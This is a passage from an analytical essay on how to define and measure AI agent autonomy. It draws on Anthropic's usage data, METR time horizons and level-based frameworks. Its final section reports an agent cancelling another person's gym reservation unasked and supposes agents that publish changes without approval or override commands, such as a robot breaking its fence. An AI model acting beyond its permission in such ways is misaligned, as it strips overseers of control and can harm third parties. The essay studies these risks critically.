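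The growth was smooth and did not jump when Anthropic released new models. The company infers that better models weren't the only cause, and that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. This is plausible, but these causes can't be distinguished in this measurement from changes in the product or in who was using it. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Because the measure describes only one turn in a thousand, it can change when a few demanding users arrive or leave.

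Turn length resembles neglect tolerance, but it counts time whether or not the agent performs acceptably. An agent could spend 40 minutes of a 45-minute turn on a useless approach, and the turn would still count as 45 minutes. Turn length also favors slow agents, which take longer to do the same work. Anthropic offers a mode in which one model generates output 2.5 times as fast. If generating output took up a whole 45-minute turn, this mode would cut the turn to 18 minutes without changing what the agent decided alone. Slow robots had the same unearned advantage in Olsen and Wood's races.

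Anthropic also found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

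In the terms used for weapons, these users moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". The interruptions are good evidence that many of them were still paying attention, but weaker evidence that they supervised better. If experienced users ran longer turns, they had more time in each turn to interrupt. They may also have given the agent harder jobs, as Anthropic points out. People who stayed for 750 sessions may have differed all along from those who gave up, so the figures don't show that experience changed anyone's behavior.

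The agent stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. This could be a sign of the judgment that Mirsky's level 3 requires, but the reasons for stopping varied. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get a password or other access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. An agent can stop for a missing password without being able to judge its own limits. Anthropic adds that the agent may have stopped at the wrong moments or asked unnecessary questions.

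The study treats autonomy as a property of a deployment, shaped by the model, the product and the user. This view explains the findings better than a definition based only on the developer's design. All users had the same program, which by default asked for approval of each action, but many turned that setting off. A rater who read only the code would have scored a beginner's agent and an expert's agent the same.

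### Hours of difficulty and hours of independence

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, publishes estimates of their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Readers can easily mistake this figure for how long the model can work without supervision.

A horizon of 27 hours, for example, would describe the difficulty of the work, measured in human working time, not how long the model runs or goes unattended. An agent could take two hours to finish a job that would take a programmer 27, with its user checking on it every ten minutes. A different agent could watch a mailbox unattended for a month, although a person would need only a few seconds to deal with each message.

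A programmer who gives an agent ten jobs at the limit of its time horizon should expect about five to fail. An agent reliable enough to leave alone on most jobs would need a higher success rate, and the longest jobs it could complete at that rate would usually be shorter.

At the time of Anthropic's study, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly 5 hours, while the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It also warned that the two figures aren't directly comparable, so they support the conclusion only weakly. The model might have needed only 42 minutes to do 5 hours of human work, in which case its users were already giving it all the autonomy it could handle. Anthropic's internal data are stronger evidence. From August to December 2025, its staff's success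 rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

The time horizon and the measure of competence from Wang and colleagues both rate an agent by the hardest work it completes at a given success rate. Wang and colleagues object that human completion time mixes the difficulty of a task with differences in human ability. Using skilled people reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. However, human time reflects some difficulty that their step count misses, because a fault that takes an expert two days to find counts as more difficult than eight quick name changes.

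### Agents that exceed their permission

If autonomy is defined by the user's role, an agent can act with more freedom than its rating allows. Holistic AI (2026) describes a 2026 incident in which an agent helping its user book a gym class cancelled another member's reservation without being told to. Suppose the coding agent likewise published its repair without asking. Its user would still be an approver by design, at level 4, but would have been only an observer of the one action that needed approval.

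Feng and colleagues could reply that their definition concerns how developers design an agent to operate, and that this agent has malfunctioned. A bank clerk who makes an unauthorized payment doesn't gain a manager's authority. This is a good reply, and it has a practical advantage, because without a record of what the agent was supposed to do, nobody could tell that it had exceeded its permission.

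The reply works less well when the design leaves the agent to interpret the limit. A level 4 agent may be instructed to seek approval before any consequential action, and it then has to decide which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem. If the coding agent misjudged a change to the payment page as minor, it would publish the change without approval while following its instructions as it understood them. The user's role would then depend on the agent's judgment as well as the developer's decision.

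A developer can avoid this by enforcing the limit outside the agent. If the website accepts changes only with the programmer's password, and the agent has no way to obtain it, the programmer is an approver. If the limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the programmer is an approver only as long as the agent follows it. The five levels don't distinguish these two designs, though the difference matters more to the shop than the difference between a consultant and an approver.

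The user's role can also become nominal even when the agent obeys every rule. Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users may approve actions without thinking, and that an agent whose aims conflict with theirs could take advantage of this. A programmer who approved 200 repairs without reading them would still count as an approver. Counting approvals wouldn't reveal the problem, but occasionally inserting a deliberately faulty repair would show whether the programmer was still checking.

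Some departures from instructions are desirable. Mirsky wants agents to be capable of intelligent disobedience, like a guide dog that refuses to lead its owner into traffic. Such an agent would work out what its user wanted, compare the command's likely result with its own standing goals, and then suggest an alternative, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override it. If the programmer approved a repair that would delete unpaid orders, the coding agent could refuse to publish it and explain why.

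A refusal like this leaves the website as it was, and the programmer can still publish the repair by hand. Mirsky goes further for agents at level 4 and imagines a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. On the scale from Zheng and colleagues, that robot would have exceeded its permission however good its reason was. The robot might also be wrong about the fire, and a fence it can break whenever it judges that necessary gives the people outside much less protection.
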